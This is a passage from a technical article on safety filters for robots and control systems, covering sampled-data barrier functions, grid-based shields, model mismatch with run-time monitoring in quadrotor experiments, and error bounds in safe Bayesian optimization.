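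The reason is geometric. With position on the horizontal axis and velocity on the vertical axis, the input can push the state only up or down. The edge of the ellipse is vertical at its left and right tips, so a push there runs along the edge and does not change h at first. Any smooth closed curve has points like this, including each smaller curve inside the ellipse on which h is constant.

The solution is to use the overlap of two ellipses as the safe set, with one ellipse shifted towards positive velocities and the other towards negative velocities. The overlap is shaped like a lens, with corners where a single ellipse would have rounded tips. At every state in the lens, the input affects at least one of the two barrier functions, so the filter never becomes completely inactive.

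The same paper derives an upper bound on the sampling time. In simplified notation it is

Δt ≤ (1/L)·ln(1 + L·m/(K·M·V)).

Here V is the state's maximum rate of change, and L bounds how much the dynamics differ between neighbouring states. K bounds how steeply the filtered input varies with the state, and M is the largest effect a unit of input can have on dh/dt. The designer obtains the margin m by making the filter protect a slightly smaller set, where h is at least d instead of zero.

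For the robot at the wall, L is zero, K equals γ, M is 1 and m is γd, so the bound reduces to Δt ≤ d/V. The robot must not be able to travel further than the margin d during one hold. At a top speed of 3 m/s and with Δt = 0.167 s, the margin has to be at least 0.50 m. But the direct calculation for this robot showed that it needs no margin if γ is below 6, so a general bound can be much stricter than a particular machine requires.

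The experiments in the follow-up support this. In a simulation with 10,000 decisions a second, Brunke and colleagues needed margins of only 0.0002 and 0.0007 for the two ellipses, and the filter recorded no violations. With a single ellipse, the filter chattered and the system left the safe set even at this rate, and the filter's output changed so abruptly that no margin could satisfy the theorem. At 100 decisions a second, the margins the theorem requires made the filter's optimization problem infeasible, so the guarantee no longer applied. Without the margins, the filter with two ellipses behaved much as it had at the higher rate.

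A real quadrotor then flew at 60 decisions a second, with a conventional position controller that tracked an unsafe path. The flight with the one-ellipse filter oscillated and left the safe set, while the flight with the two-ellipse filter stayed inside. Since the flights differed only in their barrier functions, they are good evidence that inactivity caused the violations. They do not test the theorem, because its guarantee did not apply even at 100 decisions a second in the simpler simulation.

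### Margins for the time between decisions

Even a filter that never becomes inactive needs some allowance for what happens during a hold. The usual approach is to demand more at the moment of decision than the continuous theorem does:

dh/dt ≥ −γ(h) + ν,

where ν covers the worst change that can occur before the next decision. Methods that work this way are called sampled-data CBFs. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, measure their price in two ways. The controller margin is ν itself, since a larger ν forces the filter to intervene harder. The physical margin is the width, measured in h, of a strip along the boundary that the system may no longer be able to enter.

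Older methods calculated ν from how far the state could move during a hold and how fast the condition could change along the way. Breeden and colleagues obtained a smaller margin from the second derivative of h. If that derivative cannot fall below −η during the hold, then

h(Δt) ≥ h(0) + Δt·(dh/dt) − ½·Δt²·η.

Requiring dh/dt ≥ −(c/Δt)·h + ½·Δt·η at the moment of decision, with c between 0 and 1, keeps the lower bound on h at the end of the step at or above (1 − c)·h(0). h also provably stays non-negative throughout the step. The margin ½·Δt·η is at most half the margin derived from first-order bounds.

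The forbidden strip is then at most Δt²·η/(2c) wide. If h is a distance whose second derivative cannot fall below −5 m/s², and c is 1, the strip is up to 2.5 cm wide at a sampling time of 0.1 s and up to 2.5 m wide at 1 s. A machine that updates its control input once a second may be unable to pass through a doorway that a faster one could use. Breeden and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft changing its orientation. In some cases the older, larger margins kept the machine from completing its task, and the smaller ones let it finish.

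A margin can also conflict with the other demands on the controller. In *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025) simulated a wheeled robot that had to drive around a circular obstacle and reach a target behind it within five seconds. The controller updated its command every 0.1 s. An ordinary filter for systems of higher relative degree let the robot cut into the obstacle when the robot started out pointing straight at the obstacle or 15 degrees to one side. A filter with a margin based on the second derivative kept the robot out of the obstacle, but its optimization problem became infeasible for all four starting directions. The safety constraint was too strict for the two directions closest to the obstacle, and the deadline constraint was too strict for the other two.

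Liu and colleagues solved this by relaxing the least important part of the constraint, the limit on how quickly the robot may approach the boundary. The filter normally requires its barrier value to stay above a floor that sinks gradually towards zero. When no input would otherwise be feasible, the relaxed version may lower that floor, but never below zero, so the robot still may not cross the boundary. With this version, the robot reached the target safely from all four directions. The guarantee still depends on a correct bound on the second derivative. When an exact bound takes too long to compute, they estimate it from a few points in each interval (five in these simulations) and add a correction for what may happen between the points.

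More recent work tries to make the same basic idea easier to apply. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) describes a method that first proves a barrier valid in continuous time, then finds which constant rates γ suit the real controller. The certificate sets a lower limit on γ, and the sampling time sets an upper one. If the computer is too slow, the upper limit can fall below the lower one, leaving no valid γ. When a valid γ exists, the filter keeps the barrier non-negative throughout each hold, provided its optimization problem is feasible at decision time. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) extends worst-case bounds over a hold to teams of machines, including teams with adversarial members.

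Another option is to weaken the claim rather than strengthen the constraint. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves "practical safety", which means that the system stays inside a slightly enlarged set where h may fall to −d. Under the paper's assumptions, sufficiently fast sampling guarantees this for any d above zero. A recorded value of h = −0.01 would contradict an ordinary CBF guarantee, but it is consistent with practical safety for d = 0.02. If h = 0 already includes a physical buffer, the weaker claim may be all an engineer needs.

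### Barrier functions that work in steps

A discrete-time CBF avoids derivatives altogether. It uses a model that predicts the state at the next decision and requires

h(next state) ≥ (1 − c)·h(current state),

with c again between 0 and 1. If the model is accurate and the filter always finds a feasible input, h is non-negative at every decision. The implicit safe set algorithm relied on a step-by-step prediction of this kind.

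The guarantee does not cover the time between decisions. A robot that travels at 10 m/s and decides every 0.1 s moves one metre between decisions. It can be half a metre in front of a thin pole at one decision and half a metre behind it at the next, and the barrier function h is positive both times. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) cites such transient violations as the reason for using another kind of barrier function, designed to cover the time between samples as well.

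Discrete-time CBFs also tend to need more computation. h is generally nonlinear in the next state, so the filter can no longer rely on a quadratic program. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the filter a quadratic program for linear systems whose control invariant set is convex, meaning that it has no dents. It does so by defining h as 1 minus the factor by which the set must be scaled to put the state on its edge. A state halfway from the centre to the edge has h = 0.5, and a state on the edge has h = 0.

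The Bosch researchers ran the filter on an electric motor drive that makes a decision every 150 microseconds. They solved the quadratic program in advance for all possible states, which gave a list of 127 regions with a simple formula for each. At run time the processor only had to find the right region. The longest possible evaluation took 28.04 microseconds, well within the interval. The proof still covers only a linear model at the moments of decision, but the unprotected gaps between them last only 150 microseconds. For systems too complex for such a list, the researchers suggest training a neural network to approximate h. The state is then guaranteed only to converge to a neighbourhood of the safe set, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the network's error.

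### Shields on a grid

Shields need a finite list of states, which a continuous machine does not have. Alshiekh and colleagues assumed that someone had already built an abstraction, a finite description of how the environment can respond. To build one for a continuous system, a program usually divides the state space into cells and works out which cells each action can lead to.

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when the program finds those transitions by sampling. Its main example is a simulated ball that a player has to keep bouncing. The state is the ball's height and velocity, and every 0.1 s the player decides whether to hit the ball. A hit has an effect only if the ball is at least 4 m above the ground. The ball loses a random part of its speed at each bounce, and letting it come almost to rest on the ground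 violates the specification.

Their program divides the plane of height and velocity into square cells. In each cell it places an n-by-n grid of evenly spaced points, so n = 4 gives 16 points. It simulates each action for 0.1 s from every point and records the cell where the ball ends up. It can use the worst case for the random loss of speed. The program then plays the game described earlier, with cells in place of states, and the shield permits only actions whose recorded transitions all lead to unmarked cells.

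If the program had found every possible transition, the shield would be safe for every state in every permitted cell, though only at the moments of decision, since the program does not record what happens in between. Sampling can miss transitions, so a shield built this way is unsound. Suppose an action leads to safe cells from all 16 sampled points in a cell, but to an unsafe cell from a narrow strip between two of those points. The shield will permit the action throughout the cell, including in the strip. The mistake can spread backwards, because the program treats the cell as a safe destination and permits actions that lead to it.

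Brorholt and colleagues tested each of their shields on a million episodes played by an agent that acted at random. They chose a random agent because a trained one may have learned to avoid danger, so the shield would rarely have to intervene. For comparison, they built a shield with JuliaReach, a tool that computes a set guaranteed to contain every possible next state.

| Cell width | How transitions were found | Computing time | Result |
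|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 points per dimension | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | 4 points per dimension | 2 min 14 s | No violation found |
| 0.02 | 16 points per dimension | 11 min 3 s | No violation found |
| 0.01 | 2 points per dimension | 16 min 49 s | No violation found |
| 0.01 | 4 points per dimension | 19 min | No violation found |
| 0.01 | 16 points per dimension | 56 min 32 s | No violation found |
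| 0.01 | JuliaReach, internal time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Starting state judged unsafe |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, internal time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

With two points per dimension on the coarser grid, the shield failed to prevent an unsafe run. Using either more points or smaller cells eliminated the violation in the test. Adding points increased computing time by 24 seconds, while halving the cell width increased it by 15 minutes. In a separate check with 100 million random transitions, adding points improved accuracy more than shrinking the cells did. Three points per dimension were enough to capture over 99% of the transitions for all cell widths up to 1.

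An accuracy of 99% still leaves many missed transitions. Most do no harm, because a missed transition matters only if it leads to an unsafe cell and no sampled point in the starting cell has already led to one. Brorholt and colleagues also attribute the lack of violations in tests partly to cells often being robust to small errors.

Results for three other systems show that a grid can also make the opposite error and treat safe states as unsafe. The program has to treat all the states in a cell alike, so a few dangerous ones can make a whole large cell unsafe. For a car following another car and for an oil pump, the coarser grid made the program judge the starting state unsafe, so it found no usable shield. Halving the cell width solved the problem in both cases.

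The two errors can also cancel. On the coarsest grid for a voltage converter, the program found a shield using two points per dimension, and the shield passed its test. With three or four points, the program classified the starting state as unsafe because the extra points revealed transitions that the first shield had missed. On finer grids, the program found a shield for every number of points. This suggests that the coarse cells were too pessimistic and that the missing transitions happened to offset this. A designer who saw only that the shield passed its test would not know that it depended on this coincidence.

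JuliaReach avoids missed transitions by overestimating the set of next states. The resulting shield is sound for the model, but took about 130 times as long to compute as the sampled shield with the same cell width and four sample points per dimension. With cells 0.02 wide, the tool could not prove that any safe strategy existed. The bouncing ball is a favourable case for such tools because its motion between bounces follows linear equations. In this example, the sound shield and the sampled one permitted almost the same actions.

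Brorholt and colleagues say that their sampling method cannot give hard guarantees, so the unsafe run does not contradict their claims. A million episodes without a failure give 99% confidence that a random player fails in fewer than about 5 episodes per million. Since an episode lasts up to 120 simulated seconds, the test cannot rule out roughly one failure in ten months of continuous play. A trained player could fail more often than a random one. It is penalized for every hit, so it has a reason to wait as long as the shield allows, which is when a missed transition is most dangerous.

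## What happens when the real system moves outside the model?

A filter that uses the wrong equations will approve dangerous actions, even with a faster processor or a finer grid. Since no model is exact, most proofs allow for a limited amount of error.

### How a proof leaves room for error

The usual method adds an unknown term d to the equations of motion, dx/dt = f(x, u, d), and assumes only that d stays within a bounded set. The term can stand for wind, a weak motor or anything else the equations leave out. The designer then looks for the states from which some control strategy keeps the system safe against every d in the set.

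Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) compute these states in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* with a continuous version of the game used to build shields. The opponent knows the control input before choosing d. Real wind does not react to a quadrotor's motors, but the worst gust for the chosen input could still occur, and a controller that can beat the opponent can also cope with that gust.

This protection makes the safe set smaller. The car from the wall example can brake at 5 m/s² in the model, so it needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s. It needs 12.5 metres if worn brakes reduce that deceleration by 1 m/s², and 50 metres if d can reach 4 m/s². If d can reach 5 m/s², no moving car is in the safe set at any distance, so a designer who tries to allow for every disturbance can end up with a car that isn't allowed to move.

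A conformant model can be very simple. Krasowski and colleagues require it to cover both the system's randomness and the designer's ignorance about the system, but it can leave out detail if the disturbance set is large enough to compensate. For example, a designer can model a quadrotor as a single point that moves up and down if the bound on the disturbance d covers every effect of the rotors and the air on that point.

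### What an optimistic friction value does

A car travels at v = 20 m/s towards an obstacle. If the friction coefficient between tyres and road is μ, the car can slow down at up to μg, where g is 9.81 m/s², so it needs at least v²/(2μg) metres to stop. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) uses the same kind of condition in a machine-checked proof about a car, requiring the distance to the obstacle to exceed v²/(2B), where B is the maximum braking deceleration.

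Suppose the designer assumes μ = 0.7, a plausible value for a dry road. The proved stopping distance is 29.1 metres, and the filter starts full braking at 30 metres.

| True friction | Distance needed to stop | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.1 m | Car stops in time |
| 0.6 | 34.0 m | 6.8 m/s |
| 0.4 | 51.0 m | 12.8 m/s |

If the true friction coefficient μ is 0.6, the designer's value of 0.7 is off by only 0.1, yet the car hits the obstacle at a third of its original speed. The proof is correct, but it applies only to a road with μ = 0.7. A controller proven safe for every value from 0.4 to 0.7 would avoid both collisions, though it would have to brake 22 metres earlier than necessary on a dry road.

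Recent experiments show that standard barrier-function filters can fail when the system differs from its model. In *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026), a simulated quadrotor's dynamics and motor strength differed from the model. The quadrotor hit a spherical obstacle when using standard filters but avoided it when using a filter designed for such differences. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) reports that a real robot arm exceeded its position limit under a conventional barrier-function filter, mainly because of model error.

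A wrong model does not always cause a violation. *Learning When to Act* (2026) studies controllers that learn how long to wait between decisions, with a shield that imposes the shortest waiting time when it predicts danger. In simulation, a pendulum with 0.7 times the modelled mass swung faster than the shield predicted. The shield intervened on about 30% of the steps, and the pendulum stayed stable in all 100 episodes. The interventions probably helped because more frequent decisions leave less time for prediction errors to build up.

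*Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) reports a harder test, in which a simulated multicopter's mass, inertia and motor strength differed from the model, and it also faced wind, sensor noise and a delay of 60 milliseconds. Policies with a safety certificate stayed safe in all 200 runs, while uncertified policies trained with the same algorithm were safe in none. The certificate did not cover these conditions, so the result is evidence of a useful margin but does not guarantee safety under them. The 200 runs also came from five trained policies and 40 scenarios, so they give a less precise estimate of the failure rate than 200 independent runs would.

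### The quadrotor and the fan

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, recorded repeated violations on a real quadrotor and then prevented them with a check that ran during the flight. The quadrotor had to follow a moving target height while a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy in the air. The model described only its altitude and vertical velocity:

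vertical acceleration = k·u − 9.8 + k₀ + d,

where u is the thrust command, between 0 and 1, and k and k₀ are constants that the researchers measured on the ground with a scale. The specification required the vehicle to stay above the floor and below a ceiling at 2.8 metres.

The filter used a safety function V. For each state, V gives the smallest distance to the floor or ceiling that the vehicle would ever reach under the best possible control and the worst disturbance. The learned policy flew the quadrotor where V was positive. Otherwise, a safety policy took over and applied the thrust that raised V fastest under the worst disturbance.

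In an early test the policy started with all its weights at zero, so it let the quadrotor fall. The filter, which assumed a disturbance of at most ±1.5 m/s², switched to full thrust and caught the vehicle just above the floor. It intervened repeatedly over the next few seconds. After about 40 seconds the quadrotor climbed towards its target, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following it. Even with such a poor policy, the quadrotor never crashed, because the real system stayed within the model.

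For the fan experiment, the researchers used a lighter quadrotor that was more sensitive to wind, and widened the bound to ±2 m/s², which was ample to cover the simple model's errors in still air. About 45 seconds into the flight, they switched on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upwards. The quadrotor had to work harder to keep its attitude and sideways position, which disturbed its vertical motion in a way the model did not include. The effect was strongest near the floor.

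Without run-time validation, the quadrotor flew into the disturbed air and struck the ground several times, and it did so again the next time the target height brought it down there. With validation, the filter detected the discrepancy near the floor, overrode the policy and kept the quadrotor out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

Model mismatch is the most likely cause of the strikes, since they came after a fan was used to disturb the air, and the same filter had handled an untrained policy in calm conditions. The evidence that validation prevents them is weaker, because it comes from one published pair of flights. The test conditions also favored the method, because the fan's effect faded with height and the quadrotor could climb to safety.

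### How the run-time check works

The quadrotor measured d continually by subtracting the acceleration that the model predicted from the acceleration it observed. A Gaussian process used these measurements to estimate d, with an error bar, at every height and velocity. The check computed the probability λ that the true d at the current state was inside the bound. When λ fell below a threshold, the safety policy took over, even if V was positive.

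Suppose the bound is ±2 m/s² and the estimate of d starts at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Then λ is about 95%. If new measurements move the estimate to 1.5, λ drops to about 69%. With a threshold of 80%, the safety policy takes over while the estimate is still inside the bound, so the switch can happen before the proof's assumption fails.

Taking over early helps because the safe set contains smaller safe sets. For any α ≥ 0, the states with V ≥ α form a control invariant set. The bound therefore only has to be right along one surface V = α between the vehicle and the danger. Near the fan, the bound was wrong close to the floor, but the quadrotor could stay above that region as long as the bound was right higher up.

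Fisac and colleagues also derived a stronger check that estimates the probability that such a surface exists. It can guarantee a minimum probability of staying safe for all time, but the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once, too few to cover a surface well. The flights used the simpler check on λ, which ensures only that the safety policy will probably keep V from falling at the current state. The safe flight past the fan shows that the simpler check can work in practice, but it did not test the stronger guarantee.

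The check can also catch a bad update. In another flight, the system replaced its cautious bound with one estimated from only ten seconds of data, and the resulting safe set was too large. Measurements soon approached the edge of the new bound, and the check repeatedly kept the quadrotor away from the floor until a better estimate was ready.

### Updating the safe set

Retreating to a smaller safe set protects the machine but may prevent it from completing its task. Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) treat the retreat as temporary in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. Their system withdraws to a region where the old assumptions still hold, learns a new disturbance bound there and computes a new safe set.

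Updating the safe set can take too much computing time. The standard method divides every state variable into a grid, and a quadcopter model with ten variables and 50 grid points for each would have about 10¹⁷ points in total. Herbert and colleagues split the model into three parts, two with four variables each and one with two, which they could analyze separately without losing accuracy. With the split alone, an update took about three hours. They cut this to about two minutes by starting each computation from the previous safe set and solving it on a coarse grid before a finer one.

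A simulation repeated the fan experiment with an initial bound of ±0.3 m/s² and simulated wind that averaged up to 3 m/s². The safe set contracted when the wind started. The new method computed an updated set in 0.71 seconds, compared with 2.43 seconds for the old one, although most of the delay with both came from collecting data and fitting the Gaussian process. After the update, the vehicle could fly low again because the simulated wind pushed it upwards, away from the floor. The simulation therefore tested whether the system could lift unnecessary restrictions, but it did not reproduce the original experiment's danger of the vehicle being pushed towards the floor.

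For the ten-variable quadcopter, updating the safe set during simulated flight took 206.6 seconds on average. The vehicle must stay in the contracted set until the update finishes, and if the wind changes again before then, the new safe set will be out of date before it is ready.

### Choosing between several models

Fulton and Platzer handle mismatch by keeping a list of candidate models. A theorem prover derives two monitors from each model's safety proof, one to check proposed actions and one to check observed transitions. At each step, the filter removes every model that the last observation contradicts and permits only actions that are safe under all remaining models.

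The theorem guarantees that the system stays safe if at least one candidate model is accurate, even if the accurate one is never identified. Observations never contradict an accurate model, so the filter never removes it, and every action the filter permits must be safe under it.

On the road from the earlier example, the list might contain μ = 0.7 (dry) and μ = 0.4 (slippery). While both remain, the car has to start braking 51 metres from the obstacle. If it then slows at 6.9 m/s², the filter removes the slippery-road model and lets the car go closer before it brakes again. If it slows at 3.9 m/s², the filter removes the dry-road model and the car stops just in time. Fulton and Platzer also describe a version that chooses safe actions to distinguish the models, such as a brief test of the brakes far from any obstacle.

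In a simulation of adaptive cruise control, an unknown factor scaled the car's acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no safety violations and 204 fewer crashes than an earlier single-model method by the same researchers. The simulation met the theorem's main condition because the list of models covered the true factor.

The theorem does not guarantee safety when every candidate model is wrong. If the true friction is 0.5, the car slows at 4.9 m/s² and the filter removes both models. Every action then meets the condition "safe under all remaining models", because no models remain. Taken literally, the published algorithm would then permit the car to accelerate. An engineer using the algorithm needs a fallback for an empty list, which the theorem does not provide.

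Conditions that change during a run cause a subtler problem, because the filter never restores a model it has removed. During the first 45 seconds of the quadrotor flight, calm air would have contradicted a model in which the fan is always on, so the filter would have removed that model before the researchers switched the fan on. To keep the guarantee, the list would need a model in which the fan may start at any moment. Such a model stays on the list permanently, so the quadrotor has to fly cautiously near the floor even if there is never a fan.

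### Monitoring the assumptions of a verified network

Run-time checks can also monitor a neural network that a verifier has proved safe. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) give each assumption of the proof its own monitor, which estimates the probability that the assumption holds. If the proof needs two assumptions and their monitors estimate 0.9 and 0.8, multiplying them gives a combined confidence of 0.72.

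In one test, a simulated underwater vehicle had to inspect a pipeline while staying 10 to 50 metres from it. The proof assumed that the vehicle started from a verified combination of position and heading, and that it moved as the model predicted. In about a third of the runs, a fin got stuck and limited how sharply the vehicle could turn. When either assumption failed, the outcome was safe in only 6% of cases. In a second test, where a simulated car had to climb a hill within a set time, the outcome was safe in 18% of cases with a failed assumption. A failed assumption was a strong sign of an unsafe outcome in both systems, so the assumptions are worth monitoring.

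The monitors were less reliable than the assumptions. For the underwater vehicle, the combined confidence was higher for a randomly chosen safe case than for a randomly chosen unsafe one about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the hill test, the monitor was still overconfident in some of the cases where it reported at least 90% confidence, even after the researchers tuned it to be cautious. They suggest using it as an early warning, not as the final check on safety.

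A monitor can check only assumptions that somebody has written down. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control and verification of physical systems. They distinguish abstract guarantees, which hold for a model, from operational guarantees, which hold for the real machine in its surroundings. The assumptions link the two. About 54% of the labels they assigned concerned modelling and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, although many of the guarantees depend on good measurements. A monitor built from a paper's stated assumptions would miss a sensor fault that the paper didn't mention.

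*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using large AI models to draft monitoring rules from requirements and verification results. This might make monitors less work to write, but the proposal is a research agenda, and an engineer would still have to check that the drafted rules match the proof.

### Does the warning come in time?

Run-time checks are the main answer to the objection that real systems never match their models, but they work only if the mismatch shows up while there is still time to act. In the friction example with a single model, there is no data on how slippery the road is until the car first brakes hard, 30 metres from the obstacle. Even if a monitor could detect the error within a tenth of a second, it would be about 21 metres too late. The fan was easier to handle because the quadrotor met weak airflow before it reached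 the strong airflow near the floor.

A monitor that looks further ahead can give an earlier warning, but it may also raise more false alarms. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a monitor that predicts whether a simulated car can still complete its mission. When the monitor looked only one or two steps ahead, it reacted too late and still triggered the fallback often. On fault-free runs, it wrongly rejected 1% of decisions when looking one step ahead, 8% at four steps and 11% at six.

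With eight steps, false rejections fell back to 2%, so the trend is not consistent. The reported mission success rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only about six runs per setting. The experiment supports the claim that a very short horizon is too late, but it is too small to show which horizon is best.

### Is there still a safe action?

A timely warning helps only if some available action avoids a violation. Fulton and Platzer's method explicitly requires that, in every state, at least one action is safe under all the models still on the list. If the models disagree strongly, there may be no such action. For example, if an obstacle might move either left or right, a robot that can't stop in time may have no direction that is safe in both cases.

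One way to meet the condition is to keep a recovery manoeuvre available at all times. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) describes a system that follows a fast plan and switches to the recovery manoeuvre while it can still prove that the manoeuvre will work. The proof starts from the measured state, so it does not depend on correctly predicting where the fast plan would have led. In the test, a quadrotor had to pass an obstacle of uncertain size. An ordinary barrier-function filter collided with the obstacle and a more cautious one took a wide detour, while the new method stayed on the fast path until its single switch. However, the method assumes a bound on the obstacle's size in place of an exact model, and the true obstacle always lay within that bound. A larger obstacle would break the assumption.

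*Delay-Certified Readiness Barriers for Overactuated Multirotor Allocation Without Lipschitz Constants* (2026) uses a similar idea for a drone with more rotors than it needs. If a new command fails the safety check, the controller keeps following a plan it has already verified. In simulation, the drag on each rotor differed from the model by up to 10%, and the speed measurements contained small errors. The controller fell back on the earlier plan in 0.8% of steps and recorded no violations in 16 missions, while a method that relied on prediction had violations in three of 16. If both methods were equally reliable, all three missions with violations would belong to the prediction-based method about 11% of the time by chance, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The most robust version of the controller was also given the true error bounds, which an engineer would not normally know.

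### When other people break the rules

A proof also has to make assumptions about the other people and machines around the system. Bansal and colleagues describe two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The proof treats the other aircraft as the opponent in the game and accounts for anything it could do within its physical limits. This works when there is plenty of room. On a motorway, where any neighbouring car could swerve at any moment, the same approach would leave hardly any safe states.

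Designers therefore assume that other agents follow certain rules. Fulton and Platzer used their candidate models to express such assumptions in a simulation where a car had to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian. In one model the pedestrian stayed on the pavement, and in others they stepped into the crossing at various points. After each part of the journey, the filter restored the full list of models, because what it had learned about one road user did not apply to the next. The guarantee would not cover a pedestrian who crossed at a point that none of the models included.

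In the survey by Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, only 7.1% of the labels concerned the environment and other agents, and explicit assumptions about human behaviour were rarer still. This is partly because the survey excluded research on human-machine interaction. Even so, the survey suggests that many proofs include no explicit assumptions about how people nearby must behave for the proof to hold.

A designer can also weaken the specification to the legal or passive safety that Krasowski and colleagues describe, which does not count unavoidable collisions caused by others. Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s, and both can brake at 7 m/s². The controlled car needs half a second to react, so it keeps a gap of at least 10 metres. Another driver cuts in 5 metres ahead and immediately brakes fully. The controlled car brakes fully half a second later but still hits the other car, about 1.7 seconds after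 the other driver started braking and at a relative speed of 3.5 m/s. This collision violates a specification that forbids all collisions, but it does not violate legal safety, because the other driver left too little room.

There is a good argument for the weaker specification. No car on a busy road can prevent every collision that a reckless driver might cause, so a proof that it could would rest on a false assumption about other drivers. But whether a collision was unavoidable depends on how far back one looks. Once the other car had cut in and braked, nothing could have prevented the crash, but the controller might have avoided it by slowing down when that car began to drift across. Designers have to decide how much of this foresight to require. Until they state that choice, a report of zero violations may still include collisions, so anyone comparing two systems also needs the number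 of collisions.

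## Can error bounds learned from data support a guarantee?

A proof that allows for model error needs a number for the largest possible error, and engineers often cannot derive that number from physics. They can try to estimate it from measurements instead, usually with a Gaussian process, the kind of statistical model that tracked the disturbance in the fan experiment. For each input x, a Gaussian process gives a best estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the measurements and grows away from them. A safety rule can then treat

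μ(x) ± βσ(x)

as the range of possible true values and permit an action only if the worst value in the range is safe.

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, applies this rule to tuning, such as finding the best settings for a robot's controller. Every trial runs the real robot, and a bad setting could damage it, so suppose each setting tried must score at least 5 on some performance measure. For an untried setting, the Gaussian process predicts a score of 8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. SafeOpt may try the setting if β = 2, which makes the worst case 7, but not if β = 10, which makes it 3. The robot's safety therefore depends on the choice of β.

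### What β has to cover

Measurements alone can't justify any value of β. However many settings the engineer has measured, some function matches all the results but drops below 5 at a setting between the measured ones. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, note that no algorithm can solve this problem without additional assumptions.

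SafeOpt's proof assumes a limit on the complexity of the unknown function f, measured by its norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The engineer defines this space by choosing a kernel, a formula for how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. A common kernel equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards zero in a bell shape as they move apart. The space then consists of functions built by adding up bell-shaped bumps and dips of the kernel's width.

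The norm roughly measures the combined size of the bumps needed to build the function. A single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3. Two bumps of heights 3 and 4, far apart, have a norm of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Rapid changes increase the norm. A bump of height 1.9 and a dip of the same size have a norm of 2.7 if far apart, but about 3 if side by side.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend a value of β that a computer can evaluate once it has a limit on the norm. In slightly simplified form it is

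β = ‖f‖ + (R/√λ)·√(ln det(I + K/λ) − 2 ln δ).

Here ‖f‖ is the norm, R is a bound on the measurement noise, and λ is the noise variance that the model assumes. K is the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of measured inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The user chooses δ, the permitted probability that the function ever leaves the band, at any input, during the run.

Without noise, the second term vanishes and β equals the norm. In the tuning example, a function with a norm of 10 could be up to 10 × 0.5 = 5 below the estimate, so a band with β = 2 may be far too narrow. Calculating β requires the norm of the unknown function.

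### SafeOpt with a rule of thumb

According to Fiedler and colleagues, all the implementations of SafeOpt and its variants that they knew of avoided this difficulty by setting β heuristically, typically to a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. The theorem does not cover heuristic choices of β.

To test whether this matters in practice, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements from each. With β = 2, the function left the band at one or more points in about 27% of cases. The standard deviation of this rate across functions was 39 percentage points. The measurements covered only a quarter of the range over which they checked the band, so some of these misses may have been far from any data.

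An error bound that fails at some setting does no harm if the algorithm never tries that setting, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt itself. They ran each version 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, again with a norm of 10, and each run had 20 trials. For the versions that used the formula, δ was 1%. Final performance is 0% if the best setting found only just meets the safety threshold and 100% if it is the true optimum.

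| Version | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Formula, norm limit 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Formula, norm limit 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Formula, norm limit 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

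(LoSBO is an alternative that limits the function's slope.)

The guarantee is supposed to keep the violation rate within the 1% target for every function separately. With a norm limit of 2.5, the average rate was 0.859%, but on the worst function 13.38% of the runs had a violation. This matters because an engineer tuning one robot deals with a single function, which could be the worst one.

None of this contradicts SafeOpt's theorem, because β was too small for the theorem to apply. With the correct norm, a million runs produced no violations, although the guarantee allowed up to 1%.

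Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that several groups have reported good results with the heuristics on real robots. Where a crash does little damage, an occasional violation may be acceptable in exchange for faster learning. But SafeOpt is meant for situations in which even the first trial must be safe, and an engineer who finds a workable β by trial and error has already taken the risk that the algorithm was supposed to remove.

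### Why not choose a very large norm?

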